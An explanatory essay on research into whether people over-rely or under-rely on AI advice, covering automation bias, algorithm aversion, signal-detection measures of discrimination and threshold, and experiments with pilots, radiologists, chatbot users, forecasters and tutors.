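# Whether Training People to Doubt AI Improves Their Judgement or Makes Them Reject It

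## Two kinds of mistake and how to measure them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on many decisions. For example, a program marks a patch on an X-ray and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back, or a program recommends refusing a loan and a lender decides whether to refuse it. The person makes the final decision largely because the AI will sometimes be wrong and someone should notice. People make two opposite mistakes with this advice, following it when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right.

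One remedy is to teach people to doubt AI. Chatbots display a warning that they make mistakes, and AI literacy training explains how the systems work, what they do well and how they fail. This could improve people's judgement or just make them less willing to use AI.

A woman gets a text message that seems to come from her bank, and she asks a chatbot whether it is genuine. If the message is a fraud, she may type in her password because the chatbot wrongly says it is genuine and she believes it, or because the chatbot correctly says it is a fraud but she thinks chatbots are unreliable. Suppose she takes a short course on how chatbots fail, and afterwards believes fewer of the chatbot's answers. Whether the course helped her depends on which answers she stopped believing.

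People over-rely on AI when they accept wrong advice from it, and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who wrote in 1997 about the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. The paper's examples of over-reliance include programmers who accept generated code with security holes, and lawyers who filed a brief citing six court cases that a chatbot had invented. Automation bias can lead to over-reliance. It is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, which includes missing whatever the aid fails to flag. Under-reliance can come from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms the alternative, often after seeing it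 make a mistake.

Training people to doubt AI should produce calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. It may instead produce blanket aversion, where people accept less advice, both right and wrong.

The word "likely" matters in that definition. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has no settled definition, and quotes a common one that asks people to agree with the AI whenever it is correct and disagree whenever it is not. Nobody can do that without already knowing the answers. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that some errors follow a pattern people can learn to spot, while others are random. If all errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. Someone who follows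 a more accurate AI for this reason will sometimes accept a wrong answer, which counts as over-reliance even though she did nothing foolish. Rates over many cases are therefore better evidence of a person's judgement than a single accepted error, which shows little.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is what people do

Much of the research on AI advice asks people how far they trust it. Schemmer and colleagues adopt an older definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, in this case whether the woman acts on the chatbot's answer. People can easily have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Someone who generally trusts an adviser may also decide that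 a particular piece of advice is mistaken. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a real but loose link between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so what people said accounted for about 18% of the variation in what they did. Some studies do not observe behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a chat interface with a dashboard for industrial tasks, measured "intended reliance", meaning people's stated willingness to use the system for later decisions.

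Knowledge about AI is also an imperfect proxy for how well people handle its advice. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) observe that knowing that language models make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure. So if a course lowers trust scores and raises marks on a quiz about AI, we still don't know whether people handle AI advice better.

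### What the usual measures leave out

The simplest behavioural measure is the acceptance rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's advice. It doesn't separate right advice from wrong, and it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer alone. If the woman already thought the message was a fraud and the chatbot agreed, her decision matches the advice, but that doesn't show she relied on it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* adds that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate, so they usually judge reliance by whether the advice was right.

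To separate influence from agreement, many experiments ask people for an answer, show them the advice, and then let them revise. The switch rate is the share of cases in which people change their answer after seeing the advice, usually counted only where their first answer differed from it. This measures influence better than agreement does, but a high switch rate can mean that people abandoned wrong answers or correct ones.

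For estimates on a scale, such as a price or a probability, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance someone moved towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A buyer who values a flat at 200,000, sees an AI valuation of 240,000 and settles on 210,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is the same whether the flat is worth 190,000 or 250,000, so it doesn't show whether the buyer was right to move towards the advice. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

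*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four ways a disagreement can end when there are two possible answers and the person records one before seeing the AI's. A person who was right can keep her answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who was wrong can keep her answer or switch to the AI's correct one. Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two rates: how often people keep a correct answer against wrong advice, and how often they give up a wrong answer for correct advice. Together, the rates cover both kinds of mistake. Schoeffer and colleagues object to collecting a first answer, because in many real decisions people give no separate answer before the AI's appears, and because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it.

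Experiments vary considerably in which measures they report. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, chosen because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen reported over-reliance separately, but only eight did the same for under-reliance, although ten used Schemmer and colleagues' rate of accepting correct advice, which partly overlaps with it.

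### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separately measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept answers in general. An acceptance rate combines the two. In this model, the woman finds some of the chatbot's answers more convincing than others. The right answers are more convincing on average, because they fit better with the odd spelling or strange link that she can see for herself, but the two groups overlap, and some wrong answers are very convincing. She draws a line at how convincing an answer must be and accepts every answer above it.

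The position of the line is her acceptance threshold, which is how convincing advice must be before she accepts it. The distance between the two groups is her discrimination, which is how well she tells right advice from wrong, regardless of how willing she is to accept advice in general. Doubt raises the line, so she rejects more wrong answers but unavoidably some right ones too. To reject the wrong answers and keep the right ones, she has to get better at telling them apart.

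Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same split for people whose job is to oversee AI. They distinguish sensitivity, how well someone detects errors, from response bias, how readily they report one on given evidence. Peh and colleagues likewise attribute over-reliance to too lenient a criterion for accepting AI output, and reflexive suspicion to one that is too strict.

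The standard measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Fifty per cent becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. A d′ of zero means that someone accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The threshold is usually measured by c, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting it.

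### A hundred messages

Suppose the woman has to judge whether each of 100 messages is genuine or fraudulent, and a chatbot gives her the right answer for 80 of them. Before the course, she accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so she accepts 72 right answers and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, she is correct whenever she rejects a wrong one. She therefore judges 80 messages correctly, the same number as if she had accepted every answer.

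Suppose the course makes her warier without changing her discrimination, and she now accepts 75% of the right answers. By the formula, she then accepts about 36% of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance has fallen by two fifths, and whoever runs the course could truthfully advertise that. But she now rejects 20 right answers instead of 8, and her total drops to about 73.

Suppose instead that the course teaches her to test the chatbot's answer by checking the sender's address and where a link leads. She still accepts 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. Her total rises to 86.

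| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | d′ | c | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80 |
| Blanket doubt | 60 (75%) | about 7 (36%) | 1.03 | −0.16 | about 73 |
| Better discrimination | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 1.81 | −0.38 | 86 |
| Accepting a random 80% | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 0 | −0.84 | 68 |

The two courses led to similar rates of over-reliance, 36% and 30%, but she got seven fewer answers right after one and six more after the other. To show whether training in doubt improved people's judgement, a study therefore has to report how much right advice they accepted as well as how much wrong advice. A higher threshold is not in itself better judgement, and the right threshold depends on how often the AI is right and how serious each kind of mistake is.

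Subtracting the plain percentages would not fix the problem in such a study. Under blanket doubt, the gap between the percentages of right and wrong advice accepted widens from 30 points to 39, which looks like progress, but the woman has only raised her threshold for accepting advice. The z values correct for this, assuming that the right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width. Real data may not fit that assumption, so the number of correct answers is worth checking alongside d′.

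People can also make more of one type of error and fewer of another without any change in their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme. Some worked alone. Others saw prepared GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time, either as a recommendation or as evidence to explore without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present. Those who only explored evidence kept roughly the same threshold as people with no AI. Benk and Miller's measures of sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) describe judgements about the words, so they do not show how well anyone told right advice from wrong.

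### Why matching the AI's accuracy is not calibration

In the last row of the table, the woman accepts 80% of the chatbot's answers at random, the same share that the chatbot gets right. She accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, correctly rejects the other 4 wrong ones, and ends with 68 correct answers. Accepting everything would have given her 80. At this level of AI accuracy, every extra ten percentage points of blind acceptance add six correct answers. Schoeffer makes the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that following more advice blindly can raise expected accuracy without any better ability to tell correct advice from wrong.

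The same acceptance rate can produce very different results, depending on which answers the person accepts. The woman would have scored 100 if she had accepted exactly the 80 right answers, and 60 if all her rejections had fallen on right answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. The person's final accuracy can then be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. The paper's experiment on loan applications gave each participant twelve recommendations, four of them wrong. A single decision about a wrong recommendation therefore changes a participant's over-reliance by 25 percentage points, so only averages over many people mean much.

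Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this distinction into their definitions. They define a person's reliance level as the share of cases in which she goes with the AI, counting only those where the two disagree. They then compare her performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Part of her shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases, even if she follows it the right number of times. Unlike in common usage, over-reliance here means a reliance level above the ideal one, so a person can accept plenty of wrong advice without over-relying.

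Figures from real studies can look well matched in the same misleading way. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images into two categories with advice from a mock AI. Over some 28,000 decisions, the advice was right about 80% of the time, and people accepted 77% of it. But they accepted 85.5% of the right advice and 45.2% of the wrong advice. Their final answers were correct about 79% of the time, slightly less often than the advice.

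### Counting only disagreements

These acceptance figures still include answers that people would have given anyway, which can have a large effect on d′. Suppose someone never opens the chatbot and gets 80% of the hundred messages right on her own. If her errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, she will agree with 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Her d′ will be about 1.7, close to the best in the table, even though she never used the chatbot. So d′ calculated over all cases partly measures how good people are at the task itself. Restricting it to cases where people's own answers differ from the chatbot's brings it closer to measuring whether they know when to accept its answer over their own.

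Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did this for ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on matters ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. They counted following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. When the AI disagreed with people and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, which is an excellent record if only over-reliance is measured. But when the AI disagreed and was right, they took its advice only 34% of the time.

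Those two averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a threshold well towards rejecting advice. The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, so people who always gave way would have got about 21 right. They actually got between 17 and 18. Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminate too poorly between good and bad advice and also take too little of it, though the balance varied between tasks. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people did barely better than chance, so accepting more advice would have helped and a course that only added doubt would have made their judgements worse. On book reviews, where people and the AI both did well alone, the threshold was already close to neutral and the problem was poor discrimination.

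## When people follow wrong advice: pilots, radiologists and chatbot users

Berger and colleagues found that people often overrule AI advice when they should take it. In other settings, people accept most of the wrong advice they receive, even when they know the adviser can fail. Experiments with simulated flights, mammograms and questions about films show how strong this tendency can be and give some evidence about its causes.

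### Simulated flights

In the 1990s the aviation industry was adding computers that monitored an aircraft's systems and recommended actions, partly to reduce human error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether such aids also cause errors. They had 80 students complete eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. The students also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

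The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six events, and for six others it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told the students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could have caught every failure by glancing at another part of the screen.

An error of omission is missing an event because the aid did not announce it. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong recommendations, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

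Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research, shows that only one student resisted all six wrong recommendations, and 23% followed all six. The students failed to check the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. Afterwards they estimated that about 82% of its recommendations had been right, when the true figure was 94%.

Professional pilots made similar errors. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, researchers displayed a false engine-fire message after reminding the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, Aviation Today reports, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

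Skitka's group then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges, and told others that they had to. They taught a third group that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and explained what errors of omission and commission are and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation. Only the lesson about errors clearly helped. Students who had it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.3 for those told they had to check and 3.8 for those told they could. Working in pairs and seeing the word "Verify" made no significant difference.

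No remedy reduced errors of omission. This may be because a student can catch a wrong recommendation by checking the gauges when it appears, but can catch a missing one only by watching them constantly. Skitka analysed only the two kinds of error in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the students who had the lesson also ignored more of the correct recommendations.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

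Those students had learned their task minutes earlier, so we might expect trained specialists to do better. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. They rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard reporting scale on which higher categories generally mean a more suspicious finding. The suggestions were correct for the ten training images, then wrong for 12 of the other 40.

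Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was correct, and for 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

Under-reliance was similar across the groups, which all rejected between 18% and 20% of correct suggestions. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong. The very experienced radiologists were therefore better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, not just warier. Much of their advantage may come from reading mammograms better.

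The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced specialists, but it doesn't show how much harm AI does in a clinic. The researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and a real system may be wrong far less often or on different kinds of image. The fall from 80% to 20% compares accuracy with correct suggestions to accuracy with wrong ones, and the correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists do better than they would have alone. Some mistakes may not have come from following the suggestion, because a radiologist could also choose a different wrong category.

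In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as grounds for a hypothesis and gives more weight to trials with patients. The largest breast-screening trial in the review randomised about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and screen-reading workload fell by 44%. An aid that badly misleads people when it is wrong can still improve their overall results if it is right often enough.

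### Giving up "I don't know"

A radiologist has to classify every image, but a chatbot user can decide that she doesn't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on that choice, with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. Some people also had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model would almost always be wrong. After the first experiment, they used its recorded wrong answers instead of querying it live.

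In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions and people with access to it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. Where no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with access to it answered 9.2% correctly, so the wrong advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some non-answers. One experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Shaw and Nave had earlier found that AI lowered accuracy and raised confidence in the same way on reasoning puzzles, but they did not measure whether people declined to answer.

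In the last three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants ten cents for each correct answer, with ten cents deducted for each wrong one and no change for "I don't know". These participants could therefore expect to gain money from answering a question only if they were more than 50% sure of their answer.

| How the advice appeared | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
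|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(The reminders went only to the participants who could earn or lose money.)

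When money was at stake, the drop in correct answers caused by having AI shrank by a third or slightly more. Where people had to request the advice, those with money at stake did so less often, for example 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. But they still very rarely said "I don't know", and lost money as a result. The figures in the table imply that, when the advice appeared automatically, people with AI lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without it.

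Nearly all the advice was wrong, so anything that made people accept less of it would have raised their scores. The experiments therefore cannot show whether payment helped people recognise wrong advice or just made them warier of all advice. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether "I don't know" would become as rare with an AI that is usually right.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Skitka gave Aviation Today several explanations for the errors in the flight simulator. People tend to choose whatever takes the least mental effort. They also make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and they may defer to the computer as a smarter authority. Other researchers add that attention is limited and that some advice is hard to check.

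These causes call for different training. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish people who never look at the evidence against a recommendation, people who look at it but trust the aid more, and people who look at it without taking it in. Telling people to check might help those who never look, but it would do little for those who already look and don't take in the evidence.

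Most of the evidence suggests that people follow wrong advice because they don't check it. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with a simulated life-support system, in which an aid diagnosed faults and participants could check its diagnosis against other readings. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other, generally without having checked it properly. Only a minority of the participants who had looked at all the necessary readings followed it.

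Skitka tested deference more directly by removing the need to check the gauges. She gave 200 students written emergencies in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant, in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer, and in the aircraft scenario they generally followed the more reliable source. This counts against a general deference to computers, although the students had the reliabilities in front of them and none of the distractions of a flight. In the car and power-plant scenarios, they leaned towards whichever source called for action. The flight simulator's wrong recommendations also typically called for action, so some of the errors there may come from a preference for acting over doing nothing.

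*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. Radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at those cases less often and for less time. These missed cancers are errors of omission, and the eye-tracking results suggest that the absence of a warning affects where people look before they make any judgement.

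How much effort people make depends partly on what is at stake for them. When participants in the film experiments were paid for accuracy, they asked for the AI's advice less and gave more correct answers, even though they had learned nothing new about the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to use it. However, they did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere, so the payment may have worked by prompting people to search the web.

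A sense of responsibility is harder to impose. In simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In the student experiment, those who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Both findings are correlations, and careful people may be more inclined to feel responsible.

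The difficulty of checking advice can't fully explain why people follow it when it is wrong, because the students in the flight simulator could check at a glance and still followed most of the wrong recommendations. Difficulty probably matters more with mammograms, where radiologists can check the advice only by reading the image well themselves. That would fit the better results of the very experienced radiologists, but the inexperienced ones may equally have deferred more to the supposed AI, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

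### When following the aid is the sensible policy

The flight simulator results give some support to the argument that following a usually reliable aid can be the best policy despite its occasional errors. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed. Counting only errors of omission and commission would miss this net benefit.

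But the students could have done better still by checking the gauges beside the aid, which were always right. A student who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88, so their own judgement added almost nothing. Skitka also found that they kept the marker on target no better than the students without the aid. Following the aid without checking therefore did not seem to free their attention for the joystick, which might have made it worthwhile.

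Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong, how much a mistake costs and how much effort a check takes. If a check always exposes wrong advice, it pays when

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of following wrong advice > cost of checking

In the simulator, 6 of the 94 recommendations were wrong, or about one in 16. Checking each one was worthwhile if a mistake was more than about 16 times as bad as having to glance at the gauges. Shutting down a healthy engine is easily that bad, but a wrong answer about a cartoon turtle, with no money at stake, may not be.

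Marcoccia and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that their participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool because the advice was wrong by design. That shows that following the advice led to wrong answers, but not that it was unreasonable, since participants had no record of the model's accuracy on such questions. Three leading chatbots the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest of the six questions. The effect of payment is better evidence that people were careless. If they had followed the advice only because they had weighed it and thought it reliable, a few cents should have made little difference.

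The least experienced radiologists had the most to gain from simply following the aid. If they had accepted all 40 suggestions that came after the training images, they would have got 70% correct. Based on the rates that Dratsch and colleagues report, these radiologists got only about 62%, because they rejected a fifth of the correct suggestions.

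## When people reject good advice: forecasters, experts and the effect of seeing errors

People outside radiology also reject correct advice. Psychologists have studied this mainly with forecasts, because people still prefer human judgement even though statistical models often predict better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human when both make the same mistake.

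### Watching a model make mistakes

In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read short files on real past students, with details such as test scores and work experience. They then predicted each student's percentile among classmates on a measure that combined grades, reputation and career success. They knew that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same information.

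Three of the four groups first practised on 15 students. One group saw the model's prediction for each student and then the true result, another made their own predictions and then saw the true result, and a third did both. The fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on all of the next ten students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

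The model was the better choice for every group. Its predictions missed by an average of 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants' own, so choosing it would have earned them an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. The table shows how many people chose the model and how often participants thought each forecaster came within five percentiles. The numbers choosing the model come from the raw data reanalysed in *An example data analysis*. The actual rates of coming within five percentiles can be calculated from the average payments.

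| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Estimated success rate of the model | Estimated success rate of their own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 63% | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 23% | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | | *about 18%* | *about 14%* |

Nearly two thirds of the people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with only a quarter of those who had. Seeing its errors made people's opinion of it more accurate, since those who had not seen them thought it succeeded more than twice as often as it did. But people who had seen the errors still greatly overestimated their own performance. Those who saw only the model's errors rated themselves above it. Those who saw both the model's results and their own still rated the model slightly higher on average, yet more than three quarters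 of them bet on themselves. The researchers asked for these estimates after the bets, so some people may have adjusted them to fit their choice.

In two further experiments, participants and the model ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which the model had a much larger lead. The model was off by about four places and the participants by about eight. In the larger experiment, with 1,036 people, seeing the model perform lowered the share who chose it by about 14 percentage points. Jung and Seiter repeated that experiment in 2021 and found an effect of similar size, according to *Replication report resources*, a guide for students planning replications.

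Pride in one's own predictions can't fully explain these choices. In another experiment, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment, and they too chose the model less often after seeing it perform. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's results and a person's, and the model had done better in 83% of those cases. Even people who had seen the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

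In all four experiments that compared groups, seeing the model perform lowered participants' confidence in it, while seeing a person perform lowered confidence in that person in only one. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This may be why the model's errors lowered their confidence in it, since they would expect it to repeat them.

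Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes another explanation, from later experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti. People may accept a greater risk of a very bad forecast for a better chance of a nearly perfect one, and so prefer human forecasters, whose accuracy varies more. This explanation fits poorly with the larger airline experiment, where every group thought the model was more likely than a person to get a prediction exactly right.

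Because participants made one choice for all ten predictions, these experiments measure willingness to use an adviser at all. They couldn't accept some of the model's predictions and reject others, so the results don't show whether seeing errors affects how well people tell good predictions from bad ones.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to reverse the effect. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that a model's predictions for the same students were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. When they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles, 76% did.

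In a second experiment, with 816 people, being able to adjust the model's predictions made people more likely to choose it, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 47% of people who could not change its predictions, 71% of those who could adjust each one by up to ten percentiles, and 68% of those who could adjust each one by up to two. People allowed two percentiles used an average of 1.3, which could barely reduce errors averaging 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about being able to correct it.

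A third experiment tested whether people would still use the model after learning how far off their first ten predictions had been. More than 80% in every group used it for the next ten, usually with adjustments. Those who could adjust by up to ten percentiles missed by an average of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who used the model's predictions unchanged (18.2). People who could adjust as much as they liked missed by 20.3, and people who made their own predictions missed by 24.5.

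Participants had some choice of method, so these averages partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers decided at random who could make unlimited adjustments, and those people did worse overall than people offered limited ones. Letting people adjust the predictions improved their accuracy because it led them to use a better forecaster. They showed little sign of knowing which predictions needed changing.

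### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) reports six experiments in which people estimated quantities from a picture or made forecasts about the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. They followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Researchers asked to predict the result expected the reverse.

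The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. In the first business-school experiment, too, most people who had not yet seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms, at least for numerical tasks, and lose it with experience.

Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than another person's. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Someone can therefore prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still prefer their own judgement to both.

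The way researchers measure reliance can make people look more averse to algorithms than they are. *Not So Averse After All*, a study of managers' forecasting, notes that the traditional test asks people to abandon their own forecast for the algorithm's. Many people who refuse will still take the algorithm's forecast into account. In the first mathematics-test experiment, people who saw the model's predictions and could use them freely made predictions that differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average. The difference was about 19 percentiles among people who had to accept the model completely or not at all.

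The task probably matters too. Participants thought people were better than the model at noticing exceptional business-school students and at treating each student individually, but they did not think people had either advantage in ranking states by number of airline passengers. After participants saw errors, use of the model fell by about 40 percentage points in the student task, compared with 14 in the airline task, though the two experiments also differed in other ways, including recruitment and pay.

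### Experts who discount good advice

Expertise also weakened the preference for algorithms in Logg and colleagues' experiments. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among tutors. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Everyone first completed a short lesson on effective praise. On most questions they saw GPT-4's judgement, and the researchers arranged for these judgements to be right 80% of the time.

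When the AI gave a judgement without an explanation, the tutors went against it on 20.6% of the questions it got right, compared with 13.4% for the lay people. When the AI was wrong, the tutors followed it on 66% of questions, compared with 75.5% for the lay people. These averages give both groups a d′, a measure of how well they distinguished right advice from wrong, of about 0.4. The tutors were more reluctant to accept the AI's advice, but they were no better at telling when it was wrong.

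That scepticism might have helped if the tutors had been better judges of praise than the lay people, but without AI they got 69.6% of the questions right and the lay people got 71.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaged over all the conditions, the tutors scored 71.2% and the lay people 74.7%, while anyone who accepted all the AI's answers would have scored 80%. The tutors were also 17 years younger on average, so the groups differed in more than training. The very experienced radiologists, by contrast, were warier only of wrong suggestions. Experts may rely on AI more appropriately than other people only when they are also better at the task.

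Experts can also start to follow an AI's advice less often without ever seeing it make a mistake. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 455 people on eight questions about personal finance. Each question had two good answers among four or five options, and people answered before and after seeing the AI's advice. The AI always recommended a good answer, and nobody found out whether they or the AI had been right. For about half the participants, the AI gave advice every time. For the rest, it abstained on two randomly chosen questions and showed the message "No advice available". Those participants had read beforehand that the AI would advise them only when it judged its input to be useful.

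Everyone received advice on the last two questions. Wolczynski and colleagues classed participants as experts if they were in about the top quarter for self-rated financial skill. These experts accepted 38% of the advice if the AI had advised them on every earlier question and 53% if it had sometimes abstained. Everyone else accepted 73% after constant advice and 68% after some abstentions, a difference that could be due to chance.

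Accepting advice could improve an answer only if the first answer was poor. In those cases, the experts who received constant advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later, while the other experts accepted 61% early on and 67% later. The later difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the first group's decline falls just short of significance.
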